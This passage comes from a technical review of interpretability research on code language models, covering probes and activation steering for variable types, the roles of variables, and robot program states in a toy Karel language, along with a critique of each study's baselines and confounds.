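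| Probe trained on | Tested on | CodeLlama | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 → 74 | 87 → 71 |
| Java | typed Python | 77 → 36 | 68 → 51 |
| untyped Python | untyped Python | 84 → 61 | 85 → 76 |
| untyped Python | Java | 47 → 28 | 73 → 53 |

This design avoids the problem with the accumulators, where a probe could learn that `total` usually goes with one label. These probes learned from random names, so they could not learn to associate names with types. If misleading names lower their accuracy, the names must have changed the models' hidden states.

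It is less clear how the names changed the hidden states. The model may have taken the type from the name, or names like `var_str` may have disturbed the hidden states more generally. Gorgone and Carcassi picked each wrong type at random, so if the hidden states encoded the types in the names, the errors should have spread evenly over the other seven types. Instead, errors increased mainly between similar types. SantaCoder's probe mistook more whole numbers for floats, CodeLlama's mistook more floats for whole numbers, and both confused list types more often. Strings, which have quotation marks, were comparatively stable.

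This pattern suggests that the names made the literals harder to read, although a misleading name might change the result only when two types are already close. Sorting the errors by the type in the name would help distinguish these explanations, as would a set with truthful names, such as `var_int` for a whole number.

The fall from 77 to 36 is specific to CodeLlama. SantaCoder lost 17 points on the same transfer and 16 within Java, so CodeLlama's fall does not by itself show that whatever Java and Python share is especially fragile.

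The table may understate how much misleading names affect the models' answers, because it uses the layers where the probes did best with random names. In later layers, which are closer to the output, misleading names consistently lowered the probes' scores.

Low probe scores can also result from a software fault. After reviewers raised tokenisation as a possible confounder, Gorgone and Carcassi found that their software was splitting CodeLlama's gap marker into four tokens instead of passing it on as one. Correcting the fault raised CodeLlama's scores, and the published figures include the correction. A control task with random labels would not have revealed the fault, because the control probe scores at chance either way.

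Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that their probes can't show whether the models use type information when they write code, and they recommend activation patching as a next step.

### Do the answers follow the names?

Shen and colleagues removed annotations and revealing comments from code in 217 Python projects, then asked three models directly for the types of 317 variables. The surrounding code determined each type, and the models chose among 15 types. Replacing a variable's original name did not significantly change accuracy, which the table gives in per cent.

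| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Placeholder | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Suggests a wrong type | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

GPT-4o-mini even did significantly better with misleading names than with placeholders. This test is milder than TypeProbe's because Shen and colleagues changed only the name of the variable in question and left the other names informative. The surrounding code also contained clues such as literals. Still, the models evidently didn't need the variable's own name to get its type right.

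He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, found a much larger effect in Haskell, whose compiler can infer types by a fixed procedure. They gave models the code of 188 standard library functions, along with the types of everything each function calls, and asked for each function's own type. For example, `map` applies a function to every item of a list, and its type is `(a -> b) -> [a] -> [b]`, where `a` and `b` can be any types. In a second version, they replaced the names of functions, variables and types with labels such as `f1` and `T1`. The best model on that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 55.9%, down from 90.4% with the original names.

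Some of that drop may be due to memory. `map` is so well known that a model can recall its type from the name without reading the code, and new names prevent this. The gains from letting the models reason at length before answering support this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 78.2% to 83.5% with the original names, but from 30.3% to 51.1% with the new ones. The model could apparently recover much of what it lost without the names by working through the types. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

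### Breaking a prediction and steering it back

A wrong answer after renaming could mean that a model has learned only a shallow rule, or that it has learned a better one and fails to apply it. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, argue for the second explanation. They studied five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and real programs in Python and TypeScript, two languages in which annotations are optional. Their procedure was as follows:

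1. Hide one annotation in a program and keep the program if the model restores the right type.
2. Make random edits that don't affect the answer: rename a function's argument, delete another annotation, rename a class, or give a built-in type such as `int` a new name.
3. Stop as soon as the model predicts the wrong type.
4. Do this for hundreds of programs, and record the hidden state A at layer ℓ just before the type, in the original program p⁺ and in the edited program p⁻. The steering vector is the average difference: v_ℓ = mean of [A_ℓ(p⁺) − A_ℓ(p⁻)].
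5. Add the vector to the hidden states for other edited programs, usually at five adjacent layers, and check whether the right type returns.

In one Python program, renaming the argument `config` to `__tmp0` changed a model's prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

Depending on the model, steering in the middle layers repaired 50–60% of the TypeScript errors across all kinds of edits together, and up to 80% with renamed types alone. Putting two solved examples in the prompt almost always worked less well than steering. Vectors from Python were nearly as effective on TypeScript as TypeScript's own, and vice versa. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, and that the two languages share it.

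An earlier version of the study by Lucchetti and Guha (2024) gives exact figures for two of the five models. The table shows the percentage of errors that each vector repaired in the smaller of the two, StarCoderBase-1B.

| Edit | Language | Steering vector | Vector from the other language | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | Python | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| | TypeScript | 75 | 77 | 11 |
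| Delete annotations | Python | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| | TypeScript | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Rename variables | Python | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| | TypeScript | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All edits | Python | 36 | 27 | 16 |
| | TypeScript | 51 | 34 | 11 |

Without steering, every score would be zero, because the test contains only errors. Even a few repairs would then look like progress, so a random vector is the better baseline. The random vector repaired 10–31% of the errors, probably because the editing stopped at the first wrong answer. The right type was often still a close second at that point, and almost any disturbance could restore it.

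### Knowledge of types, or a push towards a common one?

The 2025 test sets rule out the possibility that a steering vector works by making common types such as `string` more likely in every program. Each set has 100 errors, and no type is the right answer to more than four of them. A vector that always produced the same type would fix at most 4% of the errors, and one that favoured the five most common types would fix at most 20%.

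The same vector also restores different types in different programs, so it can't contain the answers. The model must get each type from the program or from memory. This is the study's best evidence because it concerns the model's own output.

But the model may still be getting the type from a surface cue. Renaming the types leaves the variable names unchanged, so a steered model could predict an integer type because the variable is called `count`. Renaming the variables removes that cue, and in that condition the steering vector did little better than a random one, correcting 24% of errors against 17% in Python and 29% against 26% in TypeScript. The difference was larger for the larger StarCoderBase-7B (20% against 11% in Python and 26% against 9% in TypeScript), but the vector still left about three-quarters or more of the errors uncorrected. The claim that the mechanism doesn't depend on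 names is therefore weakest when the variables are renamed, which is its most direct test. Mixed edits don't provide the missing evidence, because the editing may have stopped before it reached the variable in question.

Lucchetti and Guha offer a different reason why steering sometimes fails. Several types can be valid in the same place, and a model may choose a vaguer one after an edit, such as `any` or `dict` instead of `Config`. Steering was less effective where more of the answers marked wrong were valid (a correlation of −0.69 across models, languages and edits). If renaming variables often leads to vague but valid answers, the low scores are weaker evidence about names. Scoring the repairs only on errors that a type checker rejects would separate the two explanations.

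Memorisation is another possible source. Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models had the original files in their training data. An edit may stop a model from recognising a file, and the vector may restore that recognition and, with it, the remembered type. Testing on programs written after the models were trained would rule this out.

The transfer between Python and TypeScript doesn't require a shared concept of types either. Programs in both languages received the same kinds of edits, and the vector is the average difference between ordinary programs and edited ones. The vector may partly cancel the effect of strange names, which would help in either language.

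### Does the model use the steered state as a type?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe a stricter test. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered one part of the state inside the model, left the written text unchanged, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the alteration had only pushed the model towards one particular answer.

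Ordinary steering fared worse in their study. They steered one model to translate from English to Spanish and another to put verbs into the past tense. The steering vectors worked, but they were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical difference between a run where the model does the task and one where it doesn't. Copying the hidden state at a single layer from a successful run had almost no effect. So steering can restore the right answer without restoring the state that normally leads to it.

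The type vectors are less open to this objection. Lucchetti and Guha added the average difference without enlarging it, and for renamed types, steering one layer worked about as well as steering several. But they checked only the next prediction, so the vector may affect only the choice of annotation.

TypeProbe's programs would suit the stricter test. In the Python example, changing the type represented in the hidden states for `w` from integer to string should make the model call `f_m` instead of `f_k`. If the two functions then swap bodies, the same change should make it call `f_k`. A vector that only makes a type word or a function name more likely would fail one of these two checks. The model would first have to fill such gaps correctly without intervention, and the probe scores on untyped Python give little reason to expect that SantaCoder or CodeLlama would.

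## Variable roles: matched examples, edited code and steering in one study

A variable's role is the purpose it serves in a program, such as keeping a running total or the largest value found so far. Programmers can declare a variable's type, but no keyword marks its role, so a reader has to work it out from how the variable changes. Vasson and colleagues studied roles with more controls than the studies of syntax and types used. They matched their examples, compared probes with text-only baselines, edited programs to change the role, renamed variables and intervened on the models. Their probes did well on most tests of whether hidden states contain role information, but the interventions gave little evidence either way about whether the models use it.

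### Eleven roles

In *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers*, Sajaniemi (2002) proposed roles to help people learn to program. A role describes the sequence of values a variable takes and where the new values come from. It doesn't depend on what the program does with those values, so a counter has the same role whether it selects items from a list or only appears in debugging messages. The names in the table are examples from Sajaniemi's *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*.

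| Role | What the variable does | Example name |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | keeps its first value | `maxStringLength` |
| Stepper | goes through a predictable series | `count` |
| Walker | moves through a data structure | `currNode` |
| Follower | takes the old value of another variable | `prev` |
| Most-recent holder | holds the latest input or unpredictable value | `inputData` |
| Most-wanted holder | holds the best value so far | `maximum` |
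| Gatherer | accumulates the effect of individual values | `sum` |
| One-way flag | has two possible values and changes at most once | `errorsOccurred` |
| Temporary | holds a value very briefly | `temp` |
| Organizer | stores elements that the program only rearranges | `sortArray` |
| Container | stores elements that the program adds and removes | `processQueue` |

In the six-line program from the start of this report, `total` is a gatherer and `average` is a fixed value. If line 4 were `total += 1`, `total` would be a stepper, because its values would be 1, 2, 3 and so on. So `+=` alone doesn't determine a variable's role.

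Professional programmers seem to think in similar categories. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005), in *Roles of Variables in Experts' Programming Knowledge*, asked 13 of them to sort 30 variables into groups. The groups resembled the roles (average similarity 0.51, where 1 means identical) more than they resembled stages of data flow (0.38) or forms of assignment (0.19). But the boundaries between roles are fuzzy. A variable that holds the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two, may look like a stepper to a mathematician who knows the sequence and like a gatherer to a beginner, so no single label can be right for both.

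### Labels from static analysis

Vasson and colleagues labelled variables automatically, using rules applied to a graph of each program's syntax, control flow and data dependencies. In slightly simplified form, a variable is a gatherer if it is a number that starts from a stable value and a loop then updates it using both its previous value and data other than constants and steppers. The analysis doesn't run the program, so it works on isolated files.

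The collection has 126,926 files, nearly all in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. They contain 3.5 million variables, and the rules assigned at least one role to about half of them. Three-quarters of the labels were "fixed value", and only 724 variables were labeled "follower".

To check the rules, a person labelled 660 variables without seeing the automatic labels. The person agreed with 86% of the roles the rules assigned, but the rules found only 68% of the roles the person identified. For most-wanted holders these figures were 90% and 100%, and for most-recent holders they were 67% and 47%. The sample deliberately included many variables the rules were likely to miss, so the figures don't describe the whole collection.

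Variables without a label serve as the negative examples, so when the rules miss a role, some of a probe's apparent errors will be errors in the labels. A probe may also learn the rules' specific criteria, such as requiring a loop, instead of the role as a programmer would understand it.

### Matched pairs and text-only baselines

The five models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, have 2 to 12 billion parameters. They process code from left to right, so when a model reaches the name `total` in `total = total + price`, it has not yet processed the rest of the line, which determines the variable's role. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted a line such as `print(total)` after the statement and probed the hidden state at the inserted name.

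The researchers paired each variable that had a given role with one that lacked it, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration (local variable, parameter or class member). Among the candidates, they preferred variables whose surrounding code had a similar length and number of loops and branches, and whose names were similar in length and spelling. This produced 4,238 test pairs on which a probe gains little from patterns such as long functions containing more gatherers.

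Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.913, averaged over roles and layers. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen variable with the role higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Matching is never perfect, so the study also trained two classifiers that had no access to the models. One received only the variable's name and the other only the code up to the inserted name, both represented as counts of short character sequences.

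The probes beat both baselines for every role in every model. On a subset of 1,100 pairs, the name baseline reached an AUROC of 0.602 and the code baseline 0.740. The matching had evidently removed most of the information in the names. The margin over the code baseline was narrow for some roles, however. For most-wanted holders, the code baseline reached an average precision of 0.90, against 0.95 for the probes. (Average precision is another measure of ranking, and giving every variable the same score would yield 0.5 on these pairs.)

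Counts of character sequences are also a fairly weak baseline. They record that `+=` occurs in the code, but not reliably which variable it updates. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes hidden states for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, added a stronger baseline built on sentence embeddings from a separate model. A small classifier trained on the syntax tree would be a good equivalent for variable roles. Vasson and colleagues also report no probe on an untrained network, so some of the probe's advantage could come from the way any transformer mixes neighbouring tokens.

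### Removing the role and keeping the name

The matched variables still come from different programs, so a stricter test compares a program with an edited copy in which the same variable no longer has the role. For example, changing `total += price` to `total = price` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. Vasson and colleagues made 1,698 such pairs and counted how often each method gave the original a higher score than the edited copy.

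They ran the same tests on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a hidden state as a few active features. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Method | Matched pairs (AUROC) | Edited pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| Probe on 64 features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
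| One feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |
| Code text only | 0.740 (subset) | 75% |
| Name only | 0.602 (subset) | 50% |

The variable's name is the same in both versions, so the name baseline can't distinguish them and scores 50%. The code baseline scores 75% because the edits change the text, and removing a `+=` makes code look less like a gatherer. The probes' 81–88% should therefore be compared with the code baseline. The difference of 6 to 13 points is the study's best evidence that the hidden states reflect what the variable does.

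No single feature beat the code baseline on average, and probes on 64 features at best matched it. The features in Gemma 3 4B suggest why. In one layer, the feature that best predicted one-way flags is described in a public catalogue as "boolean data types". Its AUROC was 0.949 on matched pairs but 0.354 on edited ones, worse than guessing. The matching didn't require both variables to be Boolean, so a feature could do very well on the matched pairs by detecting Boolean values, regardless of whether a flag ever changes back. The feature for gatherers is described as "initialization to zero", and editing the update doesn't remove that cue either.

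The probes' accuracy also depends on where they read. At the second of the four layers tested in each model, probes trained at the variable's original occurrence ranked only 50–59% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 79–92% at the end of the statement and 86–92% at the inserted name. The low figures are expected because the edit often comes after that original occurrence. The end-of-statement figures show that the inserted line did not create most of the signal.

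A variable called `total` that only holds the latest price is odd, and a probe could respond to that oddness rather than to the missing role. An edit that rewrites the update but keeps the role, such as `total = total + price`, would test this. Some edits may also not have removed the role, since language models made that judgement. They accepted 330 of 333 edits in the last round, but their judgement wasn't independent because their instructions included the automatic labels and the proposed edits. Nobody ran the programs, and no human reviewers checked the edits independently.

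### Good ranking and bad classification

Comparing a probe's score with a threshold also gives a yes-or-no classification. Vasson and colleagues set the thresholds on a separate collection of matched pairs and then applied them to the edited programs. The probes still classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role, although they usually scored them lower than the originals.

Here are invented scores for six pairs, with a threshold of 0.50.

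| Pair | Original | Edited | Original ranked higher? | Edited version labelled as having the role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.85 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes | no |
| E | 0.75 | 0.30 | yes | no |
| F | 0.65 | 0.70 | no | yes |

The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly (83%). It correctly accepts all six original variables but correctly rejects only two of the six edited versions, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 33%) / 2, or about 67%. In the study, balanced accuracy on edited pairs was 61–64%.

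A ranking score can't reveal this problem. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same criticism of AUROC in medicine, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a doctor has to decide about one patient at a time.

The likely cause is that an edited program is a much harder negative than those used to set the threshold. An edited gatherer still has a suggestive name, starts at zero and sits inside a loop. If the probe gives weight to all of these, the edit removes only part of the score, and the rest may exceed a threshold meant to exclude unrelated variables. Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of mixing is possible.

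Moving the threshold can help. At 0.72, the invented probe would accept five of the originals and only two of the edited versions. But finding that threshold requires edited programs, and the best value might differ between kinds of edit. Training the probe on edited programs would be more informative, because it could show whether the hidden states can be used to separate them cleanly from the originals. Vasson and colleagues trained on several other kinds of negative example, but not on edited programs. The errors are therefore evidence against reading a role from these particular probes, but weaker evidence that the model itself confuses the two programs.

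### Renaming only the variable

Renaming a variable changes the cue in its name without changing its role. For each of the 11 roles, Vasson and colleagues took 100 test pairs and gave both variables neutral names. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The name baseline fell from 0.602 to 0.492, as expected, and the code baseline fell from 0.740 to 0.723.

Reliance on the variable's own name therefore can't explain the probes' success, but the name still influences some individual decisions. About 11% of decisions changed for variables that have the role and 12% for variables that don't, and balanced accuracy fell from 83% to 81%.

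All other names and comments stayed as they were. If a function called `sum_prices` has the comment "add up the prices", renaming `total` to `x7` leaves two strong hints. Shen and colleagues' test of types had the same limitation. Renaming every identifier and deleting the comments would be a harder test, but it would also make the code stranger.

Recovery also varied by language. For steppers, AUROC ranged from 0.682 in JavaScript to 0.972 in Python. An average over languages can therefore hide cases where the probe has learned little.

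### Adding and removing role directions

To test use, Vasson and colleagues had three Gemma models write solutions to 121 short Python problems, each with three tests. They tested 11 features in each of the two smaller models and 9 in the largest, covering five roles, and intervened along each feature's direction d in two ways:

- Addition is ordinary steering. The researchers added the direction at every generated token, with the strength that most often produced the role on a separate set of problems.
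- Removal changes the model's weights so that no layer can write anything along the direction. With d̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, each relevant matrix W becomes W − (W d̂ᵀ) d̂.

The automatic rules then determined whether the role had appeared in the new program or disappeared from it. These are the results for removal, counting each pair of feature and problem.

| Model | Role disappeared | …and the new program passed the tests | …and the original had passed too |
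|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks that the models need these directions to write variables with the role, because a role also disappears when a program turns into nonsense. When the gatherer features were removed from Gemma 3 4B, the code parsed cleanly both before and after removal in only 4 of 30 cases. Part of the failure rate predates the intervention, since the three models had solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 problems before it.

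Adding features had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that the study presents in detail induced the missing role in only 10–19% of cases. But adding stepper features raised the frequency of calls to `range`, a common way of counting in Python, by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 9 in Gemma 3 4B. These features may promote code that often accompanies a stepper more than they promote the role itself.

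### Comparison with random directions

Almost any large change to a model makes its output worse, so the damage from removing a direction means little by itself. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in BERT by removing the directions that carried a grammatical property and, separately, the same number of random directions. If removing the random directions does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

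Vasson and colleagues compared each role feature with ten randomly chosen features from the same layer. Removing the role features produced a passing program with a changed role 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random features did. Adding the role features did so 0.9 to 1.9 points more often than adding random ones. The 95% intervals for all six differences included zero.

The results are slightly better when judged by roles alone. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the gatherer feature suppressed gatherers more often than any of its random controls did, although the share of problems solved fell by 33 percentage points. Removing the most-wanted-holder feature suppressed that role every time, but so did removing at least one random feature.

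The comparison between targeted and random steering is cleanest when both are equally strong. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, scales each random vector to the length of the steering vector. A second experiment by Vasson and colleagues did this too, and considered only strengths that did not reduce the number of programs that passed on 12 practice problems. In 10 of 11 combinations of model and role, the best permitted strength was zero.

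The exception was the most-wanted holder in Gemma 2 2B, tested on five problems. The probe's direction induced the role in three problems and the feature's direction in four, compared with one and none for the two random directions. But each targeted direction produced only one program that both had the role and passed, as did one of the random directions. Five problems are too few to show whether the targeted directions produce such programs more often than random ones.

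### What a failed intervention can and cannot show

These results rule out the strong claim that the tested directions can reliably change a variable's role while keeping the program correct. They don't show that the models ignore roles when they write code, because the intervention may have been too crude.

That has happened before with a similar method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment. The original technique removed hundreds of directions for grammatical relations, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. Removing as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so there was no evidence that the model used grammatical relations. A more precise technique, applied to the same model and property, removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy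 to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%.

Another weakness is that Vasson and colleagues selected features by how well they predicted a role in existing code. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features which detect something in the input are rarely the ones that affect the output. In one example, a feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour is suboptimal.

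The choice of layer also matters. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris, and in the Qwen3 models the best layer was always about 80% of the way through. The second experiment on roles steered one layer about halfway through each model. Roles may work differently from cities, but a failure at one depth doesn't show that steering would fail at others.

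Another problem is that the probes recover the role of a variable in existing code, whereas the interventions test whether a direction makes the model write a new variable with that role, in a program that must then work. A model could recognise a gatherer and use that information only to continue the code, for instance by dividing the sum by the number of items. Lucchetti and Guha's type steering had a much easier target, a single annotation.

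A closer test would give the model a finished loop that updates a variable called `x7`, followed by `average =`. The continuation `x7 / len(prices)` is sensible if `x7` is a gatherer, but not if it only holds the latest price. Replacing the hidden states after the loop with those from the edited program should therefore make the division less likely. The names and the rest of the code would be identical in the two runs, and the model would not have to write a whole program.

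The answer might also differ for larger models, since none of the probed models has more than 12 billion parameters. In a separate test, Vasson and colleagues asked models directly whether a variable had a given role, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B was right 72% of the time, about 6 percentage points more than the 12B version, and accuracy rose with size in every family they tested. Larger models may represent roles more clearly, or they may only be better at answering questions about them.

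## Program states in a toy language whose data source is known

With human-written code, a rival explanation is always possible, because nobody knows exactly why the programmer chose a particular name, layout or length. With a synthetic language, the researcher writes the generator that produces the training data, so the cause of every token is known. The researcher can also decide what to withhold from the model.

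*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a toy language with a known data source to test whether a model trained only to predict text can learn what programs do. Jin and Rinard concluded that it can, because their probes recovered intermediate program states that do not appear in the training text. The main objection is that the probes may have computed those states from the instructions. Jin and Rinard tested this objection by changing what the instructions mean.

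### A robot on a grid

The language is a reduced version of Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s. A robot stands on an 8-by-8 grid that contains obstacles and markers, and a program can use five instructions:

- `move` takes the robot one square forward, unless an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's square.

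There are no loops, conditions or variables, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

Each training example has five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 examples with random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and trained a 350-million-parameter model on them from scratch. The text includes the grids from before and after the program runs but none of the intermediate grids, and it has no variable names or comments that could hint at them.

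In the test, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that fitted all five. It could choose only valid instructions, so every program was grammatical. Its progress had three phases:

| Part of training | Correct programs | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| First half | about 10% | often very repetitive programs |
| Third quarter | 10% to 25% | much more varied programs |
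| Last quarter | 25% to 92.4% | equally varied and increasingly correct programs |

### What the probes recovered

Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden states, averaged over the layers, while it was writing. They trained probes on these states to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. At the end of training, it was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for an MLP with one hidden layer and 82.3% for an MLP with two.

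In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose with the share of correct programs (R² of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.82). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from about ten snapshots of a single training run in which both quantities increased over time. Training time is a confounder in the strict sense, and any other ability that improved steadily over the same period would also have correlated with correctness.

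In the first half of training, the probes sometimes scored well although most of the model's programs were wrong. About a fifth of the way through, for instance, the model answered every task with nine `pickMarker` instructions. The robot never moves in that program, so its state is trivial to predict.

Memorised grids are another possible explanation. To test it, Jin and Rinard trained only on programs with at least six instructions, so the training text never included the result of running only the first few. The larger MLP still predicted the robot's position correctly 93.3% of the time after one instruction and 74.9% after five. Accuracy would decline gradually like this if the model tracked the robot step by step and its errors accumulated. The results for direction showed some sign of recall, as the linear probe's accuracy rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six,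 the shortest length in the training data.

Jin and Rinard also found that the larger MLP could predict the state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% from assuming that the robot stays in its true current state. They suggest that the model represents what it intends to write. But the prompt contains the final grids, so a hidden state can include information about where the robot ends up without any plan for getting there. When the researchers blanked out the final grids and made the model follow the original programs, the score fell to 53.9%.

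### Does the probe do the interpreting?

If the hidden state contains only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, a probe trained on the correct robot states could learn to carry out the instructions itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensics analyst given a pile of data and told to find the robot's movements in it. A clever analyst could report the movements even if the pile contained only raw instructions, by following them.

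Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't settle this. Random labels don't follow from the instructions, so a probe that interprets programs would fail on them and its selectivity would look excellent. Jin and Rinard needed labels that do follow from the instructions, but by different rules. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Keep the trained model, the programs it wrote and the recorded hidden states.
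2. Give the instructions new meanings.
3. Run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and record the new robot states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new robot states from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its score with the original probe's.

They did this with two altered languages:

| Instruction | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | move | turn left |
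| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |

Programs of two instructions are enough to show the logic. The robot starts facing north with no obstacles nearby.

| Program | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight`, `move` | one square east, facing east | one square west, facing west | one square north, facing west |
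| `turnRight`, `turnLeft` | at the start, facing north | at the start, facing north | one square north, facing east |
| `pickMarker`, `putMarker` | at the start, facing north | at the start, facing north | at the start, facing north |

If the hidden state contains the instructions, a probe can learn to apply any of the three sets of rules, and its score should stay about the same. If the hidden state contains only the robot's original position and direction, a probe can't distinguish the second program from the third. These programs end differently under the adversarial meanings, so the new probe must get at least one of them wrong. A drop in the score therefore counts against the syntactic record hypothesis.

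The flip meanings should cause a smaller drop. Without obstacles, the new path is a mirror image of the old one, so a probe that can extract the old path can reflect it to get the new one.

These are the scores for the current state, in per cent:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

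The scores fell in every case, and fell more for the adversarial meanings, as predicted. Jin and Rinard therefore rejected the hypothesis that the hidden states contain only a record of the text.

That conclusion is compatible with the hidden states recording the program's instructions as well as the robot's state, and the scores suggest that they do. The larger MLP reached 76.1% under meanings that the model had never encountered. For the state two instructions earlier, it reached 83.1%, only 2.3 points below its score for the original meanings. The MLP could hardly have scored this well unless the hidden states preserved much of the instruction sequence.

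### What if the altered language is harder?

The argument assumes that the original and altered languages would be equally easy for a probe that had only a record to work from. To make the comparison fair, Jin and Rinard only reassigned existing meanings and kept the structure of the programs the same. The adversarial language meets both conditions but is still harder. Four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two of five in the original.

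The difference is easy to calculate if all five instructions are equally common. Someone who knows only the robot's starting direction can guess its direction after one instruction with 60% accuracy in the original language, because three instructions leave it unchanged. In the adversarial language, the best guess is right 40% of the time. After two instructions, the best guess is that the robot faces the way it started, and the probabilities are

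original: 0.6² + 2 × 0.2² = 0.44

adversarial: 0.2² + 2 × 0.4² = 0.36

Part of the adversarial drop could thus come from the labels, whatever the hidden states contain.

The flip language doesn't have this problem. It has as many turns as the original, so a probe that interprets instructions should handle it just as easily. The drops of 1.7 to 5.9 points in the flip column are therefore better evidence than the larger adversarial drops, but they could also arise because the final grids in the prompt follow the original meanings. A hidden state that merely copies text from the prompt can help a probe find where the robot ended up under the original rules, but is less useful for finding where it would end up under other rules.

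Jin and Rinard's experiment with blank final grids removes this advantage. The table compares the percentage-point drops for the state one instruction back, where scores without final grids were highest.

| Probe | Flip, grids shown | Flip, grids blank | Adversarial, grids shown | Adversarial, grids blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
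| MLP, two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Without the final grids, the drop almost disappeared for the equally hard language and remained for the harder one. With the linear probe, most of the remaining adversarial drop came from the robot's direction, the feature that the extra turns make harder to predict. After two instructions, the drop was 25 points for direction, 4 for position and 1 for obstacles.

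None of this shows that the model lacks a representation of the robot. Blank final grids never occurred in its training, and a probe that finds the original path can reflect it to get the flipped one. But neither language provides a clean test, because flipped states are too easy to derive from the original ones and adversarial states are inherently harder to predict.

The best evidence against the difficulty objection is how the drops changed during training. They were close to zero for both languages in the middle phase and became positive only as the model learned to write correct programs. A fixed difference in difficulty should have produced a gap earlier. However, the probes performed worst in the middle phase, so the hidden states may have contained too little information for any difference in difficulty to show.

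A better altered language would swap `turnRight` with `pickMarker` and `turnLeft` with `putMarker`. It would still have two instructions that turn the robot, one that moves it and two that do neither. The program `turnRight`, `move` would take the robot one square north, and no reflection of the original path would give that answer. Repeating the comparison on an untrained model would also help, because any drop there would have to come from the labels.

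### Putting the probe inside the causal graph

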